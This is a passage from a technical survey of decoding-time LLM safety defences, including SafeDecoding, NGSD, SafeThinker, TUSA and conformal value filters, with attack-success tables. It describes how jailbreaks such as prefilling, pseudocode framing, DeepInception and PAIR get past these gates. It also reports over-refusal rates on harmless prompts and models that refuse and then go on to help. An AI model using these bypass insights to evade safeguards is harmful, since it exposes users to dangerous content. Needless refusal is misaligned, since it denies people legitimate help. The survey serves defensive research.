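Medical training doesn't always reduce safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general counterparts and found that UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

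*TRIDENT* (2025) covers finance, medicine and law, and several of the least safe specialised models were legal or financial. Legal models often treated an unethical request as a question from a client and suggested workarounds or litigation strategies. Some models in the benchmark refused to give unethical legal advice but then listed tactics that a user could misuse. A trigger that checks only the opening words would classify such an answer as a refusal.

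The form of the answer matters as well as the subject. *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?* (2024) introduced TechHazardQA, a set of about 7,745 harmful questions that a model can answer either in prose or in pseudocode, which describes a procedure in the style of a computer program. Banerjee (2025), in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, lists the dataset's seven areas, including biotechnology, nuclear technology, chemical weapons, cybersecurity and finance. Asking for pseudocode increased unethical answers by between about 2% and 38%, depending on the model and the prompting method. A guard trained mostly on prose could miss such answers because they look like ordinary technical work.

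*SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) tests a safety method on altered Llama-2-7b-chat models, using a smaller version of TechHazardQA. The models were altered with ROME, which rewrites a stored fact directly in a model's weights. This is a much narrower change than training a model for medicine or law, so the results are only indirect evidence about specialised models.

SafeInfer has no trigger and intervenes at every token in two stages. First, it adds a fixed vector, calculated from examples of safe answers to harmful questions, to the model's activations. Second, it steers the model away from the outputs of a second copy fine-tuned on about 100 harmful answers. For each possible next token, it takes the higher of the two models' probabilities, rescales these values to add up to 1, and subtracts 99% of the result from the first model's probability.

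For example, suppose the first model gives "Sure" and "Sorry" probabilities of 0.5 each, while the harmful copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The higher values for each word are 0.9 and 0.5, which rescale to 0.64 and 0.36. After the subtraction, "Sure" scores −0.14 and "Sorry" scores 0.15, so the model refuses.

| Attack success rate | Before editing | After editing | After editing, with SafeInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
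| AdvBench | 20.0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 24.5% | 0% |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6% | 43.6% | 3.2% |
| TechHazardQA, plain questions | 43.0% | 45.9% | 6.3% |
| TechHazardQA, pseudocode | 86.2% | 88.3% | 23.7% |

Editing made the model less safe on some benchmarks and safer on others, so these numbers don't show that edits generally erode safety. The levels may also be high because GPT-4 judged whether each answer raised ethical concerns, which an answer can do without helping anyone cause harm.

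SafeInfer worked much less well on pseudocode than on plain questions. Since the method acts on every token, the remaining 23.7% failure rate can't come from failing to activate, so the intervention must have been too weak. Because it has no trigger, the method also changes harmless answers, though the measured effect was small. On the unedited model, the refusal rate for harmless XSTest prompts rose from 17.8% to 20.1%.

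### An uncertainty gate on specialised models

*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* tests uncertainty gates on models for code, maths and medicine. It compares NUDGING and BLENDIN with its own method, CREST, which doesn't use confidence. CREST lets the specialised model write up to 15 tokens, then compares its activations with those from known safe and unsafe outputs of the same model. If the activations are closer to the unsafe ones, CREST steers them for the next 50 tokens in a direction derived from a general safety-trained model.

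| Model and measure | No intervention | NUDGING | BLENDIN | CREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, insecure code (lower is better) | 18% | 17% | 18% | 14% |
| Mathstral-7B, safe responses on XSTest | 92% | 95% | 92% | 96% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, refusals of unsafe medical questions | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The medical model was already so safe that the test could hardly show an improvement. The code test is more informative, and NUDGING made almost no difference on it. With 351 prompts, one percentage point is three or four answers.

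*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* attributes this weakness to confidence. A specialised model can use its expertise to write harmful text with high confidence, so NUDGING doesn't call its second model. However, in the paper's speed test on 50 coding prompts, NUDGING called the second model an average of 30.7 times per prompt, so few of the insecure programs are likely to have been written without any such call.

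There are two other possible explanations. The gate may have opened at harmless places, such as comments and variable names, and stayed closed at the insecure line. Or it may have opened at the insecure line, but the second model, a general one from the same family, wrote equally insecure code. We would need the top-1 probabilities at the insecure lines to tell which happened, and the paper doesn't report them.

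It is therefore plausible that specialisation makes harmful answers more confident, but this has not been established. Training on many similar documents should make a field's standard phrases and procedures more predictable, including the dangerous ones. Post-training multiplied confident errors in Huang and colleagues' trivia experiments, which is consistent with this. But in one of those experiments, fine-tuning a model to answer in full sentences reduced the number of errors above the 0.95 threshold, so the style of the training data can outweigh the effect of added knowledge. A direct test would collect harmful answers from a specialised model and the general model it came from, then compare the models' confidence at the words that make the answers harmful.

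Making the gate fire more often would also be risky in these models. When Qwen3-8B guided Mathstral through BLENDIN, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. In most of the wrong answers, Mathstral had already reached the correct result, but the guidance kept it writing after it would have stopped, and the grader took a later number as the answer.

CREST's results depend heavily on setting the threshold for each model. Its standard threshold is halfway between the average scores of the model's own safe and unsafe outputs. When the coding model was given a fixed threshold of 0.2 instead, insecure code fell to 10%, but the share of programming problems it solved dropped from about 23% to 5%. At 0.8, insecure code rose to 19%, slightly more than with no intervention.

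## Stepping in when a safety-tuned model disagrees

When a model is confident in harmful text, its own next-token probabilities don't reveal the problem, but comparing them with a second model's may. If developers train the second model to refuse harmful requests, its probabilities should differ sharply from the first model's when the first is about to comply. The second model is called the safety expert, and this section uses "base model" for the model that writes the answer, even if that model has also had safety training.

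### SafeDecoding: the first two tokens

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, noticed that when a jailbreak succeeds, words that open refusals are usually still among the model's top candidates. "Sure" has the highest probability, but "Sorry" is not far down the list. Their method trains an expert to push such words to the top:

1. The researchers collect 36 harmful requests from 18 categories.
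2. The base model answers each request twice, and GPT-4 keeps only the answers that clearly refuse.
3. A copy of the base model trains on these refusals, at most 72 of them, for less than a minute.

During generation, the software considers only tokens that rank highly in both models, and lengthens the two lists until they share at least five. It then scores each shared token:

score = p(base) + 3 × (p(expert) − p(base))

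The score equals the base model's probability when the models agree, and the factor of 3 amplifies any difference between them. Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the expert gives them 0.4 and 0.3. "Sure" then scores 0 and "Sorry" scores 0.7, so the answer begins with "Sorry" even though both models gave "Sure" the higher probability.

SafeDecoding does this for the first two tokens of every answer, and then the base model continues alone. The only trigger is the position in the text. Xu and colleagues stop after two tokens because correcting every token could make answers overcautious and slow down generation, and because earlier work had shown that getting a model to begin by agreeing is enough to jailbreak it.

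On Vicuna-7b, the success rates of four well-known jailbreak methods fell from 88–100% to 0–4%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10. The safety-tuned expert scored just 3.46 on its own because it also refused harmless requests, so its influence had to be limited.

But a refusal in the first two tokens doesn't always last. In 31 of 250 responses, the model declined and then helped. The attack success rate misses these cases because it counts any answer with a stock refusal phrase as safe. For example, by that measure, only 2% of DeepInception attacks, which wrap a request in layers of fiction, succeeded against Guanaco-7b. But GPT-4 gave the same answers an average harm score of 2.54 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

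### Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding: a gate on disagreement

*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding (NGSD), which compares the base model with a safety-tuned expert at every token but corrects the base model only when their disagreement has built up. The expert is the smallest model in the base model's family, typically with about a billion parameters, so one expert can be used with several larger models. Its training includes answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

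1. Before answering, the base model rates the prompt from 0 to 10 on severity, how directly someone could act on the answer, attempts at evasion, and whether there is a specific target. The software combines the ratings into one score. If it is above 5, the correction strength α is 0.9, and otherwise it is 0.1.
2. At each token, the software calculates the risk signal, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' next-token probabilities.
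3. It shrinks a running total by a fixed fraction and adds the new signal.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, the gate opens. The software adds α × (p(expert) − p(base)) to the base model's probabilities, picks the top token and resets the total. Otherwise it keeps the base model's first choice.

The "single neuron" in the paper's title is this running total, not a neuron inside the language model. The total is modeled on a nerve cell, which fires once enough charge has built up.

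The signal is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. Suppose the models give these probabilities for the first word of a reply to a harmful request (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Base model | Expert | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| "Sorry" | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| "I" | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The differences add up to 1.80, so the signal is 0.90. The base model's entropy is 0.23 nats, so a gate that opens only when the model is uncertain would stay closed. The disagreement gate can still open because it compares the base model's predictions with those of the safety-tuned model.

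Whether one such token is enough to open the gate depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the gate opens immediately. With a threshold of 1, the base model writes "Sure" first. If the total halves at each step, the gate then opens at the next token only when the signal there is at least 0.55. One of the paper's sample answers introduces a harmful guide and then breaks off with "I cannot fulfill your request", as we would expect if the gate opened late.

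The correction strength, α, matters as much as the gate. With α at 0.9, the probability of "Sorry" rises to 0.72 and that of "Sure" falls to 0.14, so the model refuses. With α at 0.1, "Sure" still has a probability of 0.86. At that strength, the correction can never change the chosen token if the base model's top token leads the runner-up by more than about 11 percentage points. If a jailbreak disguises a request well enough for the base model to rate it as low-risk, the base model may give a harmful token such a large lead that the correction has no effect even when the gate opens.

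### Safety, refusals and usefulness

Shen and colleagues compared NGSD with SafeDecoding and with SSD, a 2025 successor to SafeDecoding that used the same small expert as NGSD. The PAIR attack uses another language model to keep rewriting the request. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the answer, here the first 20 tokens. FalseReject consists of harmless prompts that look harmful.

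| Model and measure | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD | NGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vicuna-7B** | | | | |
| PAIR attacks that succeed | 76% | 4% | 28% | 6% |
| Prefilling attacks that succeed | 67% | 67% | 32% | 4% |
| FalseReject prompts answered | 79% | 50% | 66% | 65% |
| School maths problems solved | 22% | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | |
| PAIR attacks that succeed | 10% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
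| Prefilling attacks that succeed | 49% | 46% | 5% | 4% |
| FalseReject prompts answered | 22% | 30% | 11% | 17% |
| School maths problems solved | 82% | 69% | 69% | 79% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | |
| PAIR attacks that succeed | 26% | 16% | 22% | 8% |
| Prefilling attacks that succeed | 3% | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| FalseReject prompts answered | 60% | 50% | 46% | 45% |
| School maths problems solved | 93% | 82% | 93% | 93% |

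NGSD's clearest advantage is against prefilling attacks, from which SafeDecoding gave Vicuna no protection. Part of that advantage comes from NGSD's expert rather than its gate. When Shen and colleagues ran SafeDecoding with NGSD's expert, 58% of prefilling attacks still succeeded on Vicuna but only 7% on Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the improvement on Llama came from the expert.

The paper's results show that NGSD increases false rejections, although the paper says it reduces unsafe answers without doing so. The share of FalseReject prompts that the models answered fell by 14 points on Vicuna, 5 on Llama and 15 on Qwen3. On Qwen3, which already resisted most attacks, that is a large loss for a modest gain in safety.

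SafeDecoding's poor maths results may reflect how Shen and colleagues set it up, because they describe it as correcting every token rather than only the first two. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, described below, maths accuracy was 72.2% with SafeDecoding and 72.3% without it.

Shen and colleagues don't report the share of steps on which the gate opens, which would show how selective it is. The nearest figure is total time spent on expert interventions, which was 5.45 seconds for NGSD and 31.64 for SSD across 25 harmful and 25 harmless prompts. Overall speed barely differed, at 17.8 and 17.0 tokens per second. The expert still has to run at every token, because the risk signal requires its probabilities.

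The paper also argues that its running total is a better gate than a moving average. With a threshold of 1 on Vicuna, 96% of GCG attacks succeeded against the moving average and 4% against the running total. But the risk signal is at most 1, so its moving average would almost never reach that threshold. Without any defence, the success rate was also 96%. With a threshold of 0.5, neither gate let any GCG attacks through, but 14% of PAIR attacks succeeded against the moving average, compared with 2% against the running total. A fair test would set the thresholds so that both gates open equally often.

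### SafeThinker: comparing only on doubtful prompts

*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison only for prompts that a classifier can't confidently label harmful or safe. The classifier estimates these probabilities from the base model's final layer. If the prompt is clearly harmful, the system sends a fixed refusal. If it is clearly safe, the whole answer comes from an expert, a copy of the base model trained to refuse even after a harmful beginning.

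If the two estimates are close, both models run. At each token, the software measures the cosine similarity of their probabilities, which is 1 when the distributions match. If the similarity is below a threshold, the software uses only the expert's distribution to choose the token; otherwise it blends the two distributions.

Using Llama-3-8B, Fang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. "Jailbroken" is a set of attacks that disguise the request, for example by encoding it.

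| Version | Prefilling, 20 tokens | Jailbroken | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.8% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| Expert answers every prompt | 0.6% | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| Comparison on every prompt | 7.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Base model answers "safe" prompts | 43.3% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Base model answers doubtful prompts | 43.6% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| Full system | 5.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The comparison is very effective against DeepInception. Removing it for doubtful prompts returns the attack success rate almost to its original level, so the classifier must have labeled nearly all of these attacks doubtful. But the classifier labels many prefilling attacks safe, and only the expert stops those. The expert alone also handles prefilling better than the comparison does, probably because blending restores some of the base model's influence.

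Sorting prompts first doesn't make the system noticeably safer against jailbreaks than comparing the models on every prompt. Its main benefit is that ordinary prompts need only one model to write the answer. The MT-Bench score fell only from 6.56 to 6.39, while SafeDecoding scored 5.80. The other two usefulness tests covered maths and database queries, and none of the three contains the sensitive but harmless questions on which NGSD did worse.

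Fang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack never reaches the comparison if the classifier confidently labels it safe. The expert then has to detect the danger by itself.

### TUSA: acting only when the supervisor is sure

A large difference between two models is weak evidence if one of them is highly uncertain. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* found this problem in MARA, a method in which a supervisor with only 4 million parameters accepts or rejects each token that the base model proposes. The supervisor's entropy was usually close to ln 2 (0.69 nats), the maximum for a choice between two options, so most of its decisions were little better than coin flips.

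The paper's own method, TUSA, consults the supervisor only when the supervisor is confident and the proposed word is informative. TUSA measures confidence as ln 2 minus the supervisor's entropy, so an even split in the supervisor's probabilities gives 0 and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives 0.37. It multiplies this by a measure of how rare the word is, which is close to 0 for "the" and higher for "trafficking". TUSA consults the supervisor if the product reaches a set multiple of its average over recent tokens. If the supervisor rejects the word, TUSA tries the base model's next candidate.

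Because the threshold follows the recent average, the gate often opens even when nothing is wrong. It opened on about 45% of tokens for AlpacaEval's general instructions and about 60% for SafeRLHF's safety prompts. The preference for rare words could also work against safety. Refusals begin with common words such as "I", and many of the fifty tokens that safety training affected most in Qwen2.5-7B were also common.

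TUSA includes a control that many studies of gates lack, in which the same number of interventions are made on randomly chosen tokens. An automatic judge preferred TUSA's answers to the control's by an average margin of 7.9 points on SafeRLHF and 12.2 on BeaverTails, so the gate's choice of tokens matters. But these margins combine helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper's headline gain over MARA, 15.6 points with Mistral-7B-v0.1 on SafeRLHF, combines a 36.2-point gain in helpfulness with a 5.5-point loss in harmlessness. Skipping uncertain supervision, as TUSA does, lowered harmlessness relative to MARA in 9 of 15 comparisons across five models and three safety benchmarks.

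*CoGate* (2026) also uses the expert's confidence to decide when to intervene, in this case to generate secure code. It describes an older rule, from CoSec+, that shows the opposite risk of relying too much on the base model. The security expert proposes a token, and the software accepts it only if the base model's probability for it is more than 0.3 times the expert's. If the expert gives a secure token 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.2, the ratio is 0.22 and the software rejects it. The rule is therefore most likely to reject the expert's token when the base coding model gives a high probability to a different one, which may be insecure.

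### Early help and late evidence

SafeDecoding acts before there is an answer to judge, whereas NGSD's gate can wait until the models have disagreed for several tokens. In *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding*, Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of waiting, though they studied wrong answers in maths and commonsense reasoning, not harm. In their method, a small model writes most of the solution, and a larger one adds a short passage when a predictor indicates that the small model is likely to fail.

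The small model's uncertainty at a single token was almost useless for this prediction, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53. A predictor that used the pattern of uncertainty over the whole text so far did much better, but only once it had enough text. These are its scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Text available to the predictor | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 tokens | 0.60 | 0.50 |
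| First 128 tokens | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Whole solution | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Trivedi and colleagues also altered tokens at different positions and checked whether the rest of the solution changed. Changes had less effect the later they came. A system that intervenes at token 16 can still change the outcome but has little evidence about whether it needs to. By the end it has much more evidence, but little of the solution is left to change.

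Llama-3.2-1B solved 47.8% of the GSM8K problems alone. Having the larger model revise finished solutions that the predictor had flagged raised this only to 59.8%. Inserting help at fixed positions reached 75.0%, and using the predictor to time the help reached 88.8%, though with about twice as much text from the larger model. Handing each flagged problem entirely to the larger model reached 87.8%, so most of the benefit came from identifying which problems needed help.

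The trade-off may be different for harmful answers. A wrong maths solution causes harm when someone uses the final answer, but half a set of dangerous instructions can already be useful. However, a safety system can stop the answer instead of redirecting the model, which works at any point before the dangerous part appears. Signs of harm may also come sooner than signs of a maths error, since the first few words often show whether the model is complying. Measuring the trade-off would require the same two curves for harmful answers.

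### When the two models agree on harmful text

A disagreement gate misses harmful text that the expert would also generate. In the earlier phishing email, the base model might give "suspended", "locked" and "limited" probabilities of 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03 after "Your account has been", while the expert might give them 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05. The signal would then be 0.05. The expert may have given a refusal a high probability at the first word, but by this point "suspended" is the most likely next word. Only an expert trained to break off in the middle of an answer would still disagree here, which is why that training matters so much against prefilling.

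Experts made from the base model are especially likely to share its faults. Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on Dolphin, a Llama-2 model fine-tuned to answer without restrictions. They had to instruct Dolphin to refuse in order to collect training examples for its expert. With SafeDecoding, all the DeepInception attacks still succeeded, and the success rate of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench fell from 90% to 66%.

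A small expert may also lack the knowledge needed to detect an error. If a medical model wrongly recommends ice water for a seizure and a billion-parameter expert gives that advice a similar probability, the gate stays closed. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* likewise warns that a weak supervisor may lack the nuance to handle subtle attacks.

The gate can also open needlessly because the small model lacks knowledge. A small model will often disagree with a larger one about the next step in a calculation, and the risk signal does not distinguish this from disagreement over a question about bombs. NGSD limits the damage by using the weak correction on prompts that the base model rates as low-risk. But the base model would probably rate the ice water question as low-risk too, so even an expert that knew the right answer could do little to change a wrong answer to which the base model gave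 high probability.

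## Forecasting whether the finished answer will be safe

Instead of comparing two models, a trigger can use a forecast of how likely the finished answer is to be safe if the model continues from the text so far. Einbinder and colleagues use such a forecast to filter the model's next token. They also prove a limit on how often the filter interferes with answers that would have been safe without it, a guarantee that none of the gates described so far has.

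### The value of a partial answer

The value of a partial answer is the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the prompt and the text so far, if the unmodified model writes the rest. For example, if the model could finish a half-written answer about fire hydrants in 100 equally likely ways, and 80 of them are safe, the value is 0.8. The value can rise or fall with each new token, and when the answer ends it becomes 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it isn't.

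The filter bars every next token that would bring the value below a threshold c, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to add up to 1. Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would take too long, so the software works with samples:

1. The model draws a token in the usual way.
2. A probe reads the model's activations and estimates the value of the answer with that token added.
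3. If the estimate is at least c, the software keeps the token.
4. Otherwise it draws 39 more candidates and keeps the first one that reaches c. If none does, it keeps the candidate with the highest estimate.

The method therefore draws again when the forecast drops below c. If the forecast never drops below c, the answer is the one the model would have written by itself.

Earlier methods use the value to adjust every token's probability. Controlled decoding, for example, multiplies each probability by e^(λ × value) and rescales, where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The table applies both approaches to an invented example of choosing the first word, with c = 0.3 and λ = 2.

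| Next token | Original probability | Value after this token | Probability after filtering | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.26 |
| "Sorry" | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| "I" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The chance of a safe ending is 0.48 without any change, 0.91 after filtering and 0.74 after reweighting. A larger λ would make "Sure" even less likely, but it would also affect harmless choices more. If two equally likely words have values of 0.99 and 0.90, the filter doesn't change their probabilities, but reweighting with λ = 2 changes them to about 0.55 and 0.45. Small shifts like this at every token add up, and the reweighting methods that Einbinder and colleagues tested changed every answer.

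Reweighting also carries every error in the estimated values into the token probabilities, while an error affects the filter only if it moves a token's estimated value across the threshold c.

### A limit on unnecessary interventions

If the values are exact, the share of safe answers whose value drops below c along the way, so that the filter disturbs them unnecessarily, is at most

c / (1 − c) × the mean of (1 − p) / p.

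Here p is the probability that the unmodified model answers a given prompt safely, and the mean is taken over safe answers only. If p is 0.9 for every prompt and c is 0.3, the limit is 0.3/0.7 × 0.1/0.9, or about 4.8%.

We can check this by counting. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers would end safely and 100 wouldn't, and we stop each answer the first time its value drops below 0.3. By the definition of value, fewer than 30% of the stopped answers would have ended safely, so we stop fewer than three safe answers for every seven harmful ones. Since there are only 100 harmful answers, we stop fewer than 43 safe ones, which is less than 4.8% of the 900.

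The published proof uses a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Among answers that end safely, the odds against safety, (1 − value) / value, are a martingale. In the example, they start at 1/9. The value can drop below 0.3 only if the odds rise above 7/3, 21 times their starting level. By Ville's inequality, a martingale that can't go below zero has at most a 1 in 21 chance of ever reaching 21 times its starting value. For an answer that ends safely, the chance that the value ever drops below 0.3 is therefore at most 4.8%. This limit covers the whole answer, so it is the same whether the software checks 50 tokens or 5,000.

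The mean in the formula equals the overall ratio of harmful to safe answers, because prompts with a high p produce more safe answers and so get more weight. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that Anthropic collected for safety training, 84% of the unmodified answers were harmless. The ratio is therefore 0.16/0.84, and c = 0.3 gives a limit of 8.2%.

### Setting the threshold when the value is an estimate

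Nobody knows the exact value, so Einbinder and colleagues trained the probe to estimate it. For each dataset, a language model wrote 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then labelled every answer safe or unsafe, and the probe learned to predict the label from the activations at each token. Its estimates differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the part of the answer. With errors this large, the estimated odds no longer behave like a fair game, so the proof doesn't apply.

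Einbinder and colleagues restore the limit by choosing the threshold from data:

1. The unmodified model answers a set of held-out prompts, and the researchers keep the safe answers.
2. For each safe answer, the software records the lowest estimate at any token.
3. The operator chooses α, the acceptable rate of unnecessary interventions.
4. The software sets c as high as it can while keeping the share of safe answers that drop below c slightly under α.

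For HH-RLHF, 1,000 held-out examples provided about 860 safe answers. With α at 5%, the exact rule allows 42 of them to drop below the threshold, so c is the 43rd-lowest value on the list. This procedure, called conformal risk control, keeps the expected rate of unnecessary interventions at or below α even if the estimates are poor, provided only that new safe answers come from the same source as the held-out ones. In the experiments, the measured rate stayed close to α.

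Poor estimates can still make the software miss more harmful answers. If the probe gives many safe answers low scores, the software has to lower c to avoid disturbing them, and more harmful answers then score above c.

### What the filter achieved

The experiments used three language models with at most 8 billion parameters and three datasets: HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with unmodified generation, controlled decoding, ARGS and CARDS. ARGS adds a multiple of the value to the probability of each top candidate token and picks the token with the highest total. CARDS accepts or rejects tokens at random but is more likely to accept those with higher values. All the methods used the same probe, so the comparison isolates how each one uses the probe's estimates.

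| α | Harmless answers, HH-RLHF | Answers left unchanged, HH-RLHF | Harmless answers, BeaverTails | Answers left unchanged, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% | 86.5% | 85% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 64% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 44% | 90% | 48% |
| 65% | 96% | 31% | 92.5% | 31% |
| 85% | 96% | 13% | 95% | 15% |

The filter changed the model's answers much less than the other methods did. At a given level of safety, its answers were about as helpful as theirs or slightly more helpful on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but no more helpful on PKU-SafeRLHF. However, the filter made answers noticeably safer only when the operator accepted many unnecessary interventions. At α = 5%, the small differences from the unfiltered model were well within the margin of error.

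A rough calculation for HH-RLHF shows that at α = 5%, the filter catches most harmful answers but fails to make most of those safe. If the filter changed 5% of the safe answers, then about 80 of every 100 answers were safe and unchanged. Since 83 of every 100 were unchanged, only about 3 were harmful answers that didn't set off the trigger. The other 13 or so harmful answers did set it off, but the share of harmless answers didn't rise, so most of them must still have ended up harmful. The BeaverTails figures show the same pattern.

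This makes sense because a replacement token only has to reach c. When α is small, c is low, so a token can pass even if the answer is still more likely to end up harmful than safe. At α = 45%, the same calculation suggests that almost every harmful answer set off the trigger, and replacements also had to be safer to reach the higher threshold.

The filter made some answers safer and others less safe. When a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the unmodified model began to explain how to plan a theft, but with the filter it turned to appraising and collecting jewellery. When another user asked about Molotov cocktails, the unmodified model declined and suggested legal hobbies. The filter interrupted that safe answer, and the new version began to describe what the device contains. An unnecessary intervention can therefore make an answer harmful as well as less useful.

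The safety scores also depend on the judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which labelled both the training answers and the test answers. If it misses some kind of harm, the probe learns to treat that harm as safe, and the test doesn't count this as an error. The researchers checked 280 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 256.

### No limit on misses

The 4.8% in the worked example is a share of safe answers, and there is no matching limit on the share of harmful answers that get through. Suppose a useless probe gives every partial answer an estimate of 0.99. The recalibration would set c at 0.99, no answer would drop below it, and the filter would meet any target for unnecessary interventions while missing every harmful answer.

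Einbinder and colleagues prove that the chance of a safe ending is at least c at every point in a filtered answer, but their proof holds only for exact values. With c = 0.3, the filter may accept a token after which the unmodified model would finish the answer harmfully 70% of the time.

Exact values would do better than this minimum, because a finished harmful answer has a value of 0. The filter would therefore block its last token and force the model to write something else. Estimated values don't guarantee even the 30%, because the probe can give a high score to an almost complete, plainly harmful answer. When the researchers averaged the probe's scores over the last quarter of each answer and used a cut-off of 0.5, they detected 69% of the harmful answers in HH-RLHF, 76% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 59% in BeaverTails. The filter acts on a single low score rather than an average, so its recall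 may be higher.

The value also depends on which model finishes the answer. Suppose an answer begins "The usual dose is", and the original model nearly always goes on to give safe advice, so the value is 0.95. If fine-tuning makes the model drop its warnings, the true value might be 0.5, but a probe trained on the original model's answers could still output 0.95. Fine-tuning can also shift the activations that the probe reads.

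An operator could recalibrate the threshold on safe answers from the fine-tuned model. That would restore the limit on unnecessary interventions, but it wouldn't make the probe better at detecting the new harmful answers. To improve detection, the operator would have to retrain the probe on answers from the fine-tuned model, including harmful ones.

### Forecasting from the text alone

A separate model can make the forecast from the text, without the generator's activations. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained one, called StreamGuard, to read the prompt and the answer so far and estimate how harmful the likely continuations are. If an answer begins "To build a bomb, first you must", the score should already be high because most continuations would be harmful, even though nothing dangerous has appeared yet.

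For each partial answer in the training data, four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families wrote four continuations each. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, scored the 16 completed answers from 0 to 1, and the average became the training target. In use, StreamGuard gives a new score after each token and flags the answer when two scores in a row are above 0.5.

Kavumba and colleagues tested how quickly the forecasting model reacts on 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. A flag counts as on time if it comes before that sentence ends. The comparison model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, learned to find the first token at which an answer has become unsafe. The last column shows how often each model flagged harmless answers that share vocabulary with dangerous requests. All versions have 8 billion parameters.

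| Model | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, target is the highest of the 16 scores | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, target is the lowest of the 16 scores | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| StreamGuard, continuations from Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
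| StreamGuard, continuations from Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. That is a real improvement, but the test provides little evidence of how well either guard detects harm that develops slowly, because the first sentence was already unsafe in 91% of the answers. A guard could score well by recognising a dangerous request and noticing that the model has started to comply. A flag can also count as on time even if the user has already read most of the unsafe sentence.

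Waiting for the whole answer still has an advantage. Across six general benchmarks, the version of Qwen3Guard that reads finished answers had an average F1 score (which combines recall with the accuracy of the alarms) of 83.6, compared with 81.9 for StreamGuard and 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

The last two rows of the table show how much a forecast depends on which model's continuations it predicts. The miss rate was 7.8% when Qwen2.5 7B was the only source and 4.6% when Llama 3 8B was. StreamGuard mixes four models, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. It can also run beside a generator whose activations are inaccessible. But its scores describe what those four models would probably write. If a fine-tuned generator turns harmful after an opening that the four models would have continued safely, the early score will be too low. StreamGuard can still catch the answer later, once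 harmful text appears.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a forecast to reduce false alarms instead. Its guard may flag the word "overdose" in an answer about preventing one. A second component then predicts the rest of the answer, and the system blocks the text only if that component also finds it unsafe. With the forecast, the average rate of unnecessary refusals fell from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the jailbreak success rate hardly changed, from 12.0% to 12.5%. This fits the design, because the second check runs only after an alarm, so it can cancel the alarm but can't catch anything the first check missed.

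### Harm that is hard to foresee

Studies differ on how early a forecast becomes useful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that partial answers contain most of the information about whether an exchange will be safe. *ForeSight* (2026) argues that text and output probabilities are weak, noisy signals at the very start of an answer, and uses the activations at the first token instead. Both can be right, since a partial answer may already be several sentences long.

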